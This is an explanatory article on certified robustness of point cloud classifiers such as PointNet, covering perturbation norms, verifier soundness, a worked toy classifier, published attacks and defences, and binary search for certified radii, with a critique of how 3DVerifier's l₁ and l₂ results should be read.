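# Certified robustness of point cloud classifiers: how far points can move before the label changes

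## Point cloud classifiers and what it means to verify one

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space that outline an object or a scene. A point cloud classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that labels the object in a cloud, such as a chair, airplane or bathtub. Small shifts of the points can change the label, even when a person would see no difference between the two clouds. Certified robustness is a proof that, for a given network and cloud, no shift up to a stated size changes the label. Such proofs matter most where a wrong label has physical consequences. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) lists autonomous driving, robotics and industrial inspection as such uses.

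### Point clouds and ModelNet40

Outside the laboratory, most point clouds come from lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, or from depth cameras such as Microsoft's Kinect, which record the distance to the scene at each pixel. Each point consists of three coordinates (x, y, z), sometimes with extra information such as colour. Unlike the pixels of an image, the points have no fixed places in a grid. They also have no inherent order, so a file that lists the same points in a different sequence describes the same object.

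Classification research mostly uses cleaner data. *3D ShapeNets* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2014) introduced ModelNet, a collection of 151,128 CAD models (shapes designed on a computer) in 660 categories, taken from online libraries. Paid workers checked the category labels, and the researchers then deleted floors, bystanders and other stray items by hand. A subset called ModelNet40, with 12,311 models in 40 classes, became the standard test for classifiers. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) turned each of these models into a point cloud by drawing 1,024 points at random from its surface, with larger faces receiving more points. It used 9,843 models for training and 2,468 for testing, a split that later work on verification has kept.

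A cloud made this way covers every side of the object, whereas a lidar scan covers only the side facing the sensor, and often only part of that. A proof about a ModelNet40 cloud therefore applies to a rather idealised object.

Before classification, researchers usually centre the cloud at the origin and rescale it to fit inside a sphere of radius 1. This removes differences in position and size that have nothing to do with the class. It also means that researchers state their results in units of the sphere's radius. A shift of 0.01 is one percent of that radius, or roughly 5 millimetres for a chair about a metre across and a little over 2 centimetres for a car 4.5 metres long.

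### PointNet

PointNet, which Qi and colleagues proposed, is the classifier that researchers most often try to verify. It first processes each point separately, using five layers to turn the point's three coordinates into 64 numbers, then 64, 64, 128 and finally 1,024. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, using weights learned in training, and replaces negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU). The network uses the same weights for every point. A cloud of n points therefore yields a table with n rows, one per point, and 1,024 columns, one per feature.

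PointNet then keeps only the largest entry in each column. What remains is a single list of 1,024 numbers that describes the whole cloud, and the list has this length however many points went in. Two more layers, of 512 and 256 numbers, and an output layer convert it into one number per class. These numbers are the scores, or logits, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. In symbols,

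scores(P) = γ( max { h(p₁), …, h(pₙ) } ),

where h stands for the shared per-point layers, the maximum runs over the points separately for each feature, and γ stands for the final layers.

The order of the points makes no difference because the network takes the maximum of each column. Since h treats all points alike, reordering the cloud only shuffles the rows of the table, which leaves each column's maximum unchanged. An average would have this property too, but Qi and colleagues measured 83.8% accuracy with an average and 87.1% with the maximum. An ordinary network that received the points as a plain list reached 24.2%, and sorting the list first raised that only to 45.0%.

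Because the maximum keeps only the largest value in each column, only the points that supply those values affect the scores. Qi and colleagues call them critical points, and their pictures show that these points roughly trace the object's skeleton. Any other point can move or vanish without changing the scores, as long as its value does not exceed the maximum in any column.

The full PointNet also contains two alignment networks, or T-Nets, which are meant to help the classifier recognize an object, such as a chair, when it is rotated. The first is a small PointNet that takes in the whole cloud and computes a 3×3 matrix. The classifier multiplies every point by this matrix before the shared layers, ideally bringing the object into a standard pose. The second does the same midway through the shared layers with a 64×64 matrix, since each point has 64 features there. Together they raised accuracy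 from 87.1% to 89.2% in Qi and colleagues' tests, but increased the number of learned weights from 0.8 to 3.5 million. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), who call the whole structure JANet (joint alignment network), found a larger gain in their own networks. Training accuracy was 81.31% with JANet and 74.07% in a network of equal depth without it.

The T-Net makes it harder to prove properties of PointNet. It computes a matrix from the point cloud, and the network multiplies every point by that matrix, so moving one point changes how all the others are transformed. Both factors in this product vary with the input, whereas the other layers multiply their input by fixed weights.

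### Adversarial examples, and why surviving an attack is not a proof

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the network get it wrong. Mu and colleagues credit the idea to Szegedy and colleagues' work on images. They credit the first extensive attacks on point cloud classifiers to Xiang and colleagues, who shifted existing points or generated new ones in 2019.

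PointNet is robust to random damage. When Qi and colleagues deleted half of the points, accuracy fell by only 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they chose the points to keep. Deliberate changes reduce accuracy much more. A common attack, projected gradient descent, computes which change in each coordinate would increase the network's error. It moves the points a small step in that direction, pulls any that have left the permitted range back into it, and repeats. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* that 200 such steps reduced a PointNet's accuracy from 88.3% to 7.1%, with no coordinate allowed to change by more than 0.01.

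One response is to repair the cloud before classifying it. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) describes several such defences, including DUP-Net. DUP-Net first measures how far each point lies from its nearest neighbours and removes the outliers, because it is assumed that attacks tend to leave points off the surface. A network then adds points to fill the thinned cloud back in. *DUP-Net* (2018), which introduced the method, presents its non-differentiability as a strength, since an attacker who needs derivatives would find it hard to attack the defended classifier directly.

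Sun and colleagues later broke this defence. They observed that for any particular cloud the filter keeps some points and drops others, so an attacker can treat that choice as fixed for one step, compute derivatives through the remaining points, and rerun the filter at the next step. The defended classifier still got 84.5% of clouds right under the attack used in the original DUP-Net evaluation, which targeted the bare PointNet and ignored the defence, but it got none right under the attack built for the defence. The new attack needed larger shifts on average, though Sun and colleagues judged them almost impossible to see. Even the standard gradient attack, with its limit of 0.01 and no knowledge of the filter, reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4%, so the original result depended a good deal on the choice of attack.

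Sun and colleagues also attacked GvG-PointNet++, a defence designed to detect and mask suspicious local features. They claim complete success against both defences, but their figures for GvG-PointNet++ support this only at larger shifts. With a shift limit of 0.01, the classifier still labelled 17.9% of the clouds correctly under the most effective attack. At 0.05, it labelled none correctly.

An attack can prove that a network is not robust by finding a permitted shift of the points that makes the network misclassify the cloud. But even a strong attack can't prove that the network is robust by failing, because the permitted shifts form a continuum and the attack has tried only a few hundred of them. A better search may still find one that changes the label.

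Sun and colleagues still preferred adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked clouds, to proofs. They wrote that certified methods often give only a lower bound on robustness, which they considered unhelpful in practice. With a learned replacement for the maximum, their trained PointNet kept 47.0% accuracy under attack at a limit of 0.05. Their objection has some force, because a proof that covers only minute shifts doesn't rule out a successful attack with bigger ones. But the 47.0% is the share of clouds that one attack failed to get misclassified, and a better attack could lower it.

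### Local robustness, soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network is locally robust at a given cloud. Suppose the network gives the label c to a cloud P₀, and let S be the set of clouds that an attacker may produce from P₀, for instance by moving each point by at most some distance ε. The network is locally robust at P₀ if it gives the label c to every cloud in S.

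A proof of local robustness covers only one object, so a proof for one chair does not extend to another. To describe a whole classifier, researchers repeat the proof for many test objects and count or average the results. Local robustness also does not guarantee that the label is correct. A network that labels a stool as a table, and keeps doing so however the points move, is robust at that stool. For this reason, Mu and colleagues verify only clouds that the network already classifies correctly.

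The set S contains infinitely many clouds, so a verifier cannot check them one at a time. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual alternative. The verifier encloses all the clouds in S in a simple geometric shape, then computes a second shape that is sure to contain every list of scores the network could produce from them. If the original class has the highest score everywhere in the second shape, it has the highest score for every cloud in S. The shapes may also contain clouds outside S and scores that no cloud could produce. A successful proof is still valid, but these additions can make the check fail even when no cloud in S changes the label.

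A verifier is sound if it reports "robust" only when no cloud in S changes the label. It is complete if it reports "robust" whenever no cloud in S changes the label. Soundness is essential, because without it a report of "robust" is not a proof. But soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that prints "cannot prove it" for every cloud is sound.

A sound verifier can fail to prove a true statement. Suppose that the permitted shifts affect the scores through a single quantity s, which can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The score for "chair" is 2.5 + s and the score for "table" is 2 + s, so "chair" is always ahead by 0.5 and the label is safe. A verifier that bounds each score separately computes a minimum of 2 for "chair" and a maximum of 2.5 for "table". Since 2.5 exceeds 2, it returns "cannot prove it". Both bounds are correct, but together they are too loose to prove the label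 safe, because they allow for a combination that can never occur: "chair" reaches its minimum only at s = −0.5, and "table" reaches its maximum only at s = 0.5.

An object without a certificate may be one whose label an attacker could change, or one for which the bounds were too coarse, and only an actual attack or a tighter proof can show which. Complete verifiers for neural networks encode the network exactly, as a logical formula or an optimisation problem, and use a general-purpose solver to decide. This exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large instances in a manageable time. Lorenz and colleagues considered point cloud networks too complex for this approach and used a sound but incomplete verifier instead.

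3DCertify was introduced as the first verifier for point cloud models. Other researchers were working at the same time on guarantees against adding or deleting a few points, but those guarantees are probabilistic. 3DCertify mainly covers rotations, twists and similar transformations of the whole object, though it also handles independent shifts of individual points. It works on PointNet without T-Nets.

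Mu and colleagues followed in 2022 with *3DVerifier* (journal version: Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2024), which also covers the T-Nets. They define the problem as finding the minimum adversarial perturbation, the smallest ε at which the permitted set contains a cloud that the classifier labels differently. They use a binary search over ε to find how large a shift the verifier can certify.

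## Which shifts of the points are allowed

ε limits how far the points may move, and researchers measure that distance in several ways. Two verifiers can both report 0.04 for the same cloud but prove different things if one limits the shift of each point and the other limits all the shifts together.

### Three norms

Suppose a point moves by a along the x axis, by b along the y axis and by c along the z axis. A norm turns these three changes into a single size. Work on verification uses three norms:

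- l₁: |a| + |b| + |c|
- l₂: √(a² + b² + c²)
- l∞: max(|a|, |b|, |c|)

The l₂ norm is straight-line distance. A shift of 0.01 along each of the three axes has size 0.03 in l₁, about 0.0173 in l₂ and 0.01 in l∞.

The places a point can reach with a shift of size at most ε form a ball, whose shape depends on the norm. The l₂ ball is round, the l∞ ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε, and the l₁ ball is an octahedron whose six corners lie on the axes, each at distance ε from the centre. For the same ε, the octahedron fits inside the round ball, which fits inside the cube. A proof that the label stays the same under l∞ shifts therefore also holds for l₂ and l₁ shifts at that ε, and it is the hardest of the three to obtain. The cube has about twice the volume of the round ball and six times that of the octahedron.

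The cube also lets a point move √3 ≈ 1.73 times as far towards a corner as along an axis. Because the cube doesn't turn with the object, l∞ proofs for the same chair in two different poses cover slightly different deformations of the chair. The l₂ ball allows the same distance in every direction. According to Mu and colleagues, 3DCertify supports only l∞, while their own 3DVerifier supports all three norms.

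### One limit per point or one for the whole cloud

There are two natural ways to extend a norm from one point to a cloud of n points. The per-point ball lets each point move by up to ε, regardless of how the others move. The whole-cloud ball combines all 3n coordinate changes into one vector and requires its norm to be at most ε. *AdvPC* (2019), a paper on attacks, measures l₂ in the second way.

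For l∞, the whole-cloud and per-point balls are identical, since both limit the largest change in any coordinate of any point. For l₂ they differ. If each of the n points moves by ε, the list of all coordinate changes has norm √n·ε, which is far outside the whole-cloud ball of radius ε. The whole-cloud ball always lies inside the per-point ball of the same radius, so the smallest label-changing ε is at least as large under the whole-cloud limit. It can be up to √n times larger, which is 8 times for 64 points and 32 times for 1,024 points. For l₁ it can be up to n times larger.

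The whole-cloud limit lets an attacker put all the allowed movement into one point, which may then end up far from the surface. *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2019) compared attacks that limit the movement of each coordinate, each point or the entire cloud. The attack with an l₂ limit on each point could move points in any direction and still produced no outliers. The attack with an l∞ limit could move points in only a few directions, because it used only the sign of each derivative.

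Attackers who use the whole-cloud l₂ norm have to scale their limits with the number of points, n. Sun and colleagues set theirs to δ·√(3n), with δ equal to 0.08, 0.16 or 0.32. For 1,024 points, the smallest of these limits is about 4.4, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.08 in each coordinate, where coordinates run from −1 to 1.

Papers do not always make this distinction clear. The abstract of *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* describes "global" l₂ perturbations, which suggests the whole-cloud ball, but the formal definition limits each point separately.

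### A classifier small enough to compute by hand

A toy classifier with two points on a line shows how much the choice matters. The points are p₁ = 1 and p₂ = −0.5. As in PointNet, the same function processes every point, turning p into the two features p and −p, and a maximum over the points follows:

g₁ = max(p₁, p₂) = 1
g₂ = max(−p₁, −p₂) = 0.5

There are four classes, with these scores:

A = g₁ = 1
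B = 0.5·g₁ + 0.25 = 0.75
C = g₂ = 0.5
D = g₂ − 0.3 = 0.2

The prediction is A. Since g₁ is the larger of the two coordinates and g₂ is minus the smaller one, the score difference A − C is the sum of the coordinates, p₁ + p₂. The boundary between A and C is therefore the line p₁ + p₂ = 0. The sum is currently 0.5, so the points must move enough to lower it by 0.5 before C ties with A.

If each point may move by up to ε, the sum can fall by 2ε. The cloud therefore reaches the boundary, where the sum is zero, at ε = 0.25, when the points move from 1 and −0.5 to 0.75 and −0.75. This per-point distance is the same under all three norms because each point has only one coordinate. Under the whole-cloud l₂ norm, the smallest shift that reaches the boundary consists of the same two moves, but its size is √(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.354. Under the whole-cloud l₁ norm, the size is the total distance moved,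 which is 0.5 however the two points share it.

| Norm | Distance to the A–C boundary, each point limited separately | Distance to the A–C boundary, whole cloud limited together |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| l₂ | 0.25 | 0.354 |
| l₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The ratios are √2 and 2, the largest possible for a cloud of two points.

### The worst shift and the dual norm

In a real network the difference between two scores is not a simple sum, but verifiers such as 3DVerifier replace it by something almost as simple. They compute a linear expression that never exceeds the margin, which is the score of the original class minus the score of another class:

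margin ≥ m₀ + w₁·δ₁ + … + wₙ·δₙ

Here δᵢ is the shift of point i, wᵢ holds that point's three coefficients, and m₀ is the value of the expression when no point moves. The verifier must find the shift in the ball that lowers this expression most.

For a single point with coefficients w, the largest possible drop in the weighted sum of its coordinates depends on the norm that limits the shift. Under l₂, the worst shift is directly opposite to w, and the drop is ε times the l₂ norm of w. Under l∞, the attacker can change all three coordinates by the full ε, each in the harmful direction, so the drop is ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is the l₁ norm of w. Under l₁, the worst shift spends the entire ε on the coordinate with the largest absolute coefficient, so the drop is ε times the l∞ norm of w. In general, if an lₚ norm limits the shift, the largest drop is ε·‖w‖_q, where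 1/p + 1/q = 1 and 1/∞ counts as zero. The l_q norm is called the dual of the lₚ norm. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) gives the same term as standard for verifiers of this family.

With n points, the two balls need different terms. In the per-point ball the attacker has a fresh ε for every point, and the costs add up:

per-point cost = ε·(‖w₁‖_q + … + ‖wₙ‖_q)

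In the whole-cloud ball there is only one ε to share, and the cost is a single dual norm over all 3n coefficients:

whole-cloud cost = ε·‖(w₁, …, wₙ)‖_q

In the toy classifier, both coefficients are 1 and the margin m₀ is 0.5. If each point can move by up to ε, the margin can shrink by up to 2ε, so it reaches zero at ε = 0.25. If ε instead bounds the joint l₂ norm of the shifts, the margin can shrink by up to ε times the l₂ norm of the coefficients, which is √2, so it reaches zero at ε ≈ 0.354. If ε bounds the joint l₁ norm, the multiplier is the l∞ norm of the coefficients, which is 1, so the margin reaches zero at ε = 0.5.

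Both forms have been used for other networks. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, verify networks that read a sentence as a list of word vectors. They limit each word's shift separately, so they sum the dual norms over the words. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) describes a general tool that uses one ball for the entire input, so the joint norm is correct there.

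### Which ball 3DVerifier certifies

Mu and colleagues define their problem with the per-point ball, in which the shift of every point has norm at most ε. But their formula for the final bounds contains one dual norm over all the coefficients, which is the term for the whole-cloud ball. The per-point ball needs a sum of dual norms, one for each point. Mu and colleagues took part of their method from Shi and colleagues, whose formula does have this sum.

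For l∞ the mismatch is harmless because the two balls coincide, but for l₁ and l₂ the mismatch could make a claim false. For the toy classifier, the joint l₂ norm gives a limit of 0.354. A reader who took this as a per-point limit would think both points can safely move by 0.3. But those moves can put the points at 0.7 and −0.8, where A scores 0.7 and C scores 0.8, so the label changes.

The formula might be loose notation for a correct program. In a PointNet without T-Nets, each feature before the maximum depends on only one point, so the two terms are equal up to that step. They differ only in the later layers, which combine features from different points. The paper's worked example uses l∞, so it can't be used to check whether the program is correct.

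The published results allow a partial check. A round ball of radius ε fits inside a cube that reaches ε in each direction, and a cube that reaches ε/√3 fits inside that round ball. If ε∞ and ε₂ denote the exact per-point limits at which the label can first change, it follows that

ε∞ ≤ ε₂ ≤ √3·ε∞

This holds for every cloud, so it also holds for averages over the same clouds. For a five-layer PointNet with average pooling and 64 points, Mu and colleagues report average certified radii (the largest ε for which the verifier found a proof) of 0.0122 for l∞ and 0.0433 for l₂. The l₂ radius is about 3.5 times the l∞ radius, twice what the inequality permits. The l₁ radius of 0.0553 is also too high, since it should be at most three times the l∞ radius, or 0.0366. In all nine configurations without T-Nets, the l₂ radius is between 2.9 and 4.1 times the l∞ radius.

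This suggests the whole-cloud reading, under which such ratios are unsurprising, but doesn't prove it. The inequality applies to exact limits, and certified radii are only lower bounds on those limits, so the l∞ proofs might have been much looser than the l₂ proofs. That would be odd for one method applied to nested sets, but it is possible.

The attacks in the same table are stronger evidence against reading 0.0433 as a per-point l₂ radius. If that reading were correct, every point could move by up to 0.0433/√3 ≈ 0.0250 along each axis, on average, without changing the label. But projected gradient descent found label-changing l∞ shifts averaging only 0.0222 on this network. Two other configurations show the same conflict. The per-point reading can be correct only if the attack averages leave out clouds on which the attack failed.

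The l₁ attack distances also make little sense as shifts of a single point. The other attack in the table needed an average l₁ shift of 2.5 on the same network. A single point shifted by that much would move at least 1.4 in a straight line, in a cloud that normally fits inside a sphere of radius 1. Spread over 64 points, the l₁ shift is about 0.04 per point.

It seems safest to treat the l₁ and l₂ results of 3DVerifier as whole-cloud results. Under this reading, if all 64 points move equally far, the l₂ figure of 0.0433 covers a shift of only 0.0433/8 ≈ 0.0054 for each point. The l∞ result of 0.0122 covers a Euclidean ball of radius 0.0122 around every point, so it gives a stronger per-point l₂ guarantee.

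### What a given ε means for an object

Lorenz and colleagues describe their limit of ε = 0.01 as roughly 1% of the object's size, but it is only 0.5% of the sphere's diameter. The limit applies to each coordinate separately, so a point can move up to 0.0173 diagonally. For a chair one metre across, that is almost 9 millimetres, compared with 5 millimetres along a single axis.

At ε = 0.01, the allowed shifts are small compared with the typical gap between points. If 1,024 points were spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, neighbours would be about 0.11 apart, and with 64 points they would be about 0.44 apart. Real objects have other surface areas and random sampling leaves uneven gaps, but most points still stay much closer to their own starting positions than to any neighbour's. The permitted clouds look like the original with a little measurement noise.

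The ball surrounds the cloud after centring and scaling. This slightly complicates the analysis of physical attacks, because moving the outermost point of the raw scan changes the scale factor and so moves every other point in the scaled cloud.

### What the ball leaves out

Measuring a shift with any norm requires knowing which original point each new point came from. An attacker who adds or deletes points breaks that pairing, so a proof about shifts no longer applies. In the toy classifier, adding a third point at −1.2 raises g₂ to 1.2 and changes the predicted label to C, although neither of the original points has moved. For a network that takes a maximum, deleting a point has the same effect as moving it exactly onto another point, but most points would have to move much farther than 0.01 to get there. Separate methods, based on voting, give guarantees against added and deleted points.

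Rotating an object can move its points far while keeping the distances between them the same. When the object turns by an angle θ, a point at distance 1 from the axis ends up 2·sin(θ/2) from where it started. A limit of 0.01 on how far each point can move therefore covers turns of only about 0.57 degrees. Covering a turn of 60 degrees would require a limit of 1, which would also let an attacker collapse any object into a single point at the centre of the unit sphere. Objects from different classes could then be made identical, so no classifier could label them all correctly. Lorenz and colleagues certify rotations of up to 60 degrees by treating the angle itself as the variable.

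Points can also slide along the object's surface. *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* (2019) observes that lₚ norms do not encourage such shifts, even though the points stay on the object. Even without an attacker, two random samples of 1,024 points from the same CAD model of a chair will generally be too far apart for a proof about one sample to apply to the other.

When the points of the original and altered clouds have no fixed pairing, attack papers use distances between sets. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, in which Xiang and colleagues present the first extensive attacks, uses the Hausdorff distance when it adds points. This is the largest squared distance from any added point to its nearest original point. The Chamfer distance uses the average instead of the largest. *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2021) uses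 both to keep its altered clouds close to the originals.

Lorenz and colleagues write that their l∞ limit corresponds to the Hausdorff distance, which would make their proofs more broadly useful. The correspondence holds in one direction. If no coordinate changes by more than ε, every point stays within √3·ε of its original position, so the Hausdorff distance is at most √3·ε. If each point also moves less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour, its original position remains the closest point in the original cloud, and the Hausdorff distance equals the largest straight-line shift.

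A small Hausdorff distance does not guarantee that every point has moved only a short distance. In the toy classifier, if p₁ moves from 1 to −0.5, both points sit at −0.5. Each new point coincides with an original point, so the Hausdorff distance in the attack literature's form is zero, but p₁ has moved by 1.5 and the label has changed from A to C. The usual mathematical definition also measures from each original point to the nearest new one, so it would give a distance of 1.5. With the one-sided version that the attacks use, an l∞ proof covers only some of the clouds within a given Hausdorff distance, and the clouds it misses can have a different label.

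## The smallest label-changing shift and the search for it

The minimum adversarial perturbation, ε_min, is the smallest ε at which an attacker can change the label the network gives a point cloud. It measures exactly how robust the network is at that cloud, but no known method can compute it for large networks in general. Researchers therefore use proofs to bound it from below and attacks to bound it from above.

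### The distance to the nearest failing cloud

Let S(ε) be the set of permitted clouds at the limit ε, for whichever norm and ball the researcher has chosen, and let c again be the label of the original cloud P₀. Then

ε_min = inf { ε ≥ 0 : some cloud in S(ε) has a label other than c }

Here inf stands for infimum, the greatest number that no member of the set falls below. The definition uses an infimum because a set may have no smallest member. For example, the set of all numbers above 0.25 has no smallest member, but its infimum is 0.25.

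The same number is also a distance. Let d(P₀, P) be the size of the shift that turns P₀ into P, meaning the largest shift of any single point for the per-point ball, or the joint norm of all shifts for the whole-cloud ball. A cloud P belongs to S(ε) exactly when d(P₀, P) ≤ ε, so it enters the set at the moment ε reaches its distance. The first cloud with a different label to enter is the nearest one, which gives

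ε_min = inf { d(P₀, P) : the label of P is not c }

If no cloud at all has a different label, ε_min is infinite.

In the toy classifier, moving the points to 0.75 and −0.75 gives A and C the same score, 0.75. The label a program then prints depends on a detail such as which class comes first in its list. To avoid this, one can count a tie as a failure, so that a cloud keeps its label only if c scores strictly higher than every other class. Because the scores change continuously as the points move, there is then a nearest failing cloud (if any cloud fails), and its distance is ε_min. The label is safe at every ε below ε_min but not at ε_min itself.

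Mu and colleagues require the margin to be greater than zero in their problem definition, but their worked example accepts a margin of exactly zero. The difference hardly matters in a real network, because a computed bound will almost never be exactly zero.

### A lower and an upper bound

A certified radius ε_cert and an attack distance ε_att enclose the unknown value:

ε_cert ≤ ε_min ≤ ε_att

The first inequality holds because a proof at ε_cert rules out every failing cloud within that distance, so the nearest one must be farther away. The second holds because the attack found a failing cloud, and the nearest one can't be farther away than that.

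In the toy classifier with a limit on each point, ε_min is 0.25. Suppose a sound but crude verifier can prove only that the margin between A and C is at least 0.5 − 4ε, when the exact minimum is 0.5 − 2ε. It can certify any ε below 0.125. Suppose also that an attack moves only p₁. It has to bring p₁ down from 1 to 0.5 before A loses its lead, so its attack distance is 0.5. These two results alone place ε_min between 0.125 and 0.5. Narrowing that range would take a tighter proof or a better attack.

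### Why exact values are out of reach for large networks

Once we know which ReLUs output zero and which pass their input on unchanged, the network is a linear function of the points, and the worst shift is easy to find. But if the permitted shifts can switch k of the ReLUs, there may be up to 2ᵏ combinations to consider. Taking a maximum over the points adds more cases, since the largest value of each feature may come from a different point.

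Katz and colleagues (2017) proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a close approximation to the smallest label-changing shift in the l₁ norm. But a lower bound with no guarantee of closeness is much easier to compute and can still be useful. Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018) point out in *CNN-Cert* that the hardness of the exact problem does not prevent a verifier from certifying a radius greater than zero.

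Exact methods work on small networks. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, could take several hours to find ε_min for a single input to a network with five inputs and 300 neurons. The shared layers of the full-size PointNet apply ReLU to 1,344 numbers per point, or about 86,000 for a cloud of only 64 points. Later solvers are faster, and many of these ReLUs cannot switch when the shifts are small. Still, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019) notes that, at worst, complete methods have to enumerate all the cases.

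Nobody seems to have published an exact ε_min for a full-size PointNet. Sarker, Ahmad and Dwyer (2023), in *PCV*, tried to run two verifiers, Neurify and Marabou (an extension of Reluplex), on a PointNet. Both attempts stopped with an error because their toolkit for running the verifiers accepted only two-dimensional convolutions, so the failure doesn't show how an exact solver would have performed.

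A recent line of work computes the distance directly. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, replace ReLU with a power such as t², so that every score is a polynomial in the inputs. The points where class c ties with another class t then form a surface described by a polynomial equation. Under the l₂ norm on the whole input, ε_min is the distance from the input ξ to the nearest such surface. Where the surface is smooth, the shortest line from ξ meets it at a right angle, which leads to the equations

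x − ξ + λ·(∇f_t(x) − ∇f_c(x)) = 0
f_t(x) − f_c(x) = 0

Here f_c and f_t are the two scores, ∇ is the vector of derivatives, and λ is an extra unknown. An input with n coordinates gives n + 1 equations in n + 1 unknowns. To solve them, Alexandr and colleagues start from a simpler system whose solutions are known and gradually deform it into this one, tracking every solution. They keep the nearest real solution and repeat the calculation for each of the other classes. In the toy classifier, the surface between A and C is the line p₁ + p₂ = 0, and the equations have a single solution, (0.75, −0.75). Its distance from the input is 0.354, the same as already found for the whole-cloud l₂ ball.

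The equations include no check for a third class that scores higher than both c and t at the solution, and Alexandr and colleagues prove that none is needed. On the straight path from ξ to the nearest tie of any kind, c scores higher than every other class until the end, so no third class can have overtaken it. Leaving out the check saves many equations when there are many classes.

The method still takes a lot of computation, because the number of solutions to track can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and a cloud of 64 points already has 192 coordinates. It also does not apply to an unmodified PointNet, since ReLU and the maximum are not polynomials.

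### Binary search

A verifier normally answers a yes-or-no question at one given ε. Binary search turns such answers into a radius:

1. Start with a bracket, a lower value L at which the test passes and an upper value U at which it fails. L can be 0, where the only permitted cloud is the original one.
2. Test the midpoint, (L + U)/2.
3. If the test passes, the midpoint becomes the new L. If it fails, the midpoint becomes the new U.
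4. Repeat until the bracket is narrow enough or a set number of steps is used up, then report L.

Bisection works because any cloud permitted at one ε is also permitted at every larger ε. If S(ε) contains a failing cloud, so does the set at every larger ε. An exact test therefore changes from pass to fail only once, at ε_min, and each step halves the bracket's width while keeping ε_min inside it. Ten steps shrink the bracket by a factor of 1,024.

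For the toy classifier with a limit on each point, C is the first class whose score reaches A's as ε grows, so the search only needs to check the margin between A and C. It starts with the bracket from 0 to 1 and runs as follows.

| ε tested | Smallest margin A − C (0.5 − 2ε) | Result | Bracket afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | fails | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | fails (tie) | 0 to 0.25 |
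| 0.125 | 0.25 | passes | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 0.1875 | 0.125 | passes | 0.1875 to 0.25 |
| 0.21875 | 0.0625 | passes | 0.21875 to 0.25 |

After five steps, the certified value is 0.21875, and more steps would bring it arbitrarily close to 0.25. If the test accepted a margin of zero, 0.25 would pass, and the search would return it as a safe limit even though A and C can tie there.

### What the search finds depends on the test

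With a complete verifier, L and U both approach ε_min. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* uses such a verifier on 12 classifiers of handwritten digits and runs several tests in parallel to narrow the gap between L and U faster. The reported value is still a lower bound, because the search stops before L and U meet.

With an incomplete verifier, a test can fail just because the bounds are too loose. L is still a certified radius, but U is no longer guaranteed to be above ε_min. On the toy classifier, with the crude bound of 0.5 − 4ε, L and U would both converge to 0.125, although the label is safe well beyond that.

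If the test is an attack instead, any failing cloud it finds proves that the label can change at that ε, so U is an upper bound on ε_min. Finding none proves nothing, so L is not a guaranteed lower bound. For example, the attack that moves only p₁ would find no failing cloud for the toy classifier at ε = 0.3, even though moving both points already changes the label.

The binary search used by Mu and colleagues tests a lower bound on the margin, so it finds a certified radius, which may be much smaller than the minimum adversarial perturbation, ε_min. They write that the search finds ε_min, but in their tables they correctly call the results certified bounds.

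As ε grows, an incomplete verifier can switch between pass and fail more than once, because it chooses its approximations according to how far each quantity can vary, and that choice can change with ε. For instance, 3DVerifier bounds a maximum from below using the candidate with the highest guaranteed value. Suppose the original class's score is the larger of q₁ = 1 + 2r and q₂ = 0.8 + s, and its rival's score is 0.5 + s, where r and s can each vary by up to ε. The label never changes, because q₂ alone exceeds the rival's score by 0.3 for any r and s.

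At ε = 0.18, the guaranteed values are 0.64 for q₁ and 0.62 for q₂, so the rule picks q₁. The margin is then at least 0.5 + 2r − s, which can be as low as −0.04, and the test fails. At ε = 0.25, the guaranteed values are 0.5 and 0.55, so the rule switches to q₂, and the test passes with a margin of 0.3. A search that tests 0.18 first would move to smaller values of ε and end just below 0.167, although the same verifier can certify 0.25.

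Both results are valid. A proof at 0.25 covers every cloud in that ball, including those in smaller balls, so an earlier failure to certify 0.18 does not weaken it. The largest ε that any test has certified is therefore a valid certified radius, though the search may miss a larger one.

### How 3DVerifier moves the search upward

Mu and colleagues start the search at ε = 0.05 and allow at most ten steps. The starting value must be a first guess that the search can exceed, because several of their average l₁ radii for networks without T-Nets are above 0.05, and the average l∞ radius for one network with T-Nets is 0.554.

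3DVerifier adapts the framework of CNN-Cert, a verifier for image classifiers, and IBM's *CNN-Cert* code page specifies 15 steps of binary search. *RecurJac and CROWN*, the code page for an earlier group of verifiers, also lists a default of 15 steps and describes the initial ε as not very important, because the search will find the best bound anyway. In *How to calculate the minimum r as CROWN?*, the GitHub user miaoxiaodaiblack tries to reproduce the CROWN search, setting the bracket from 0 to 1,000,000 and testing the given ε first.

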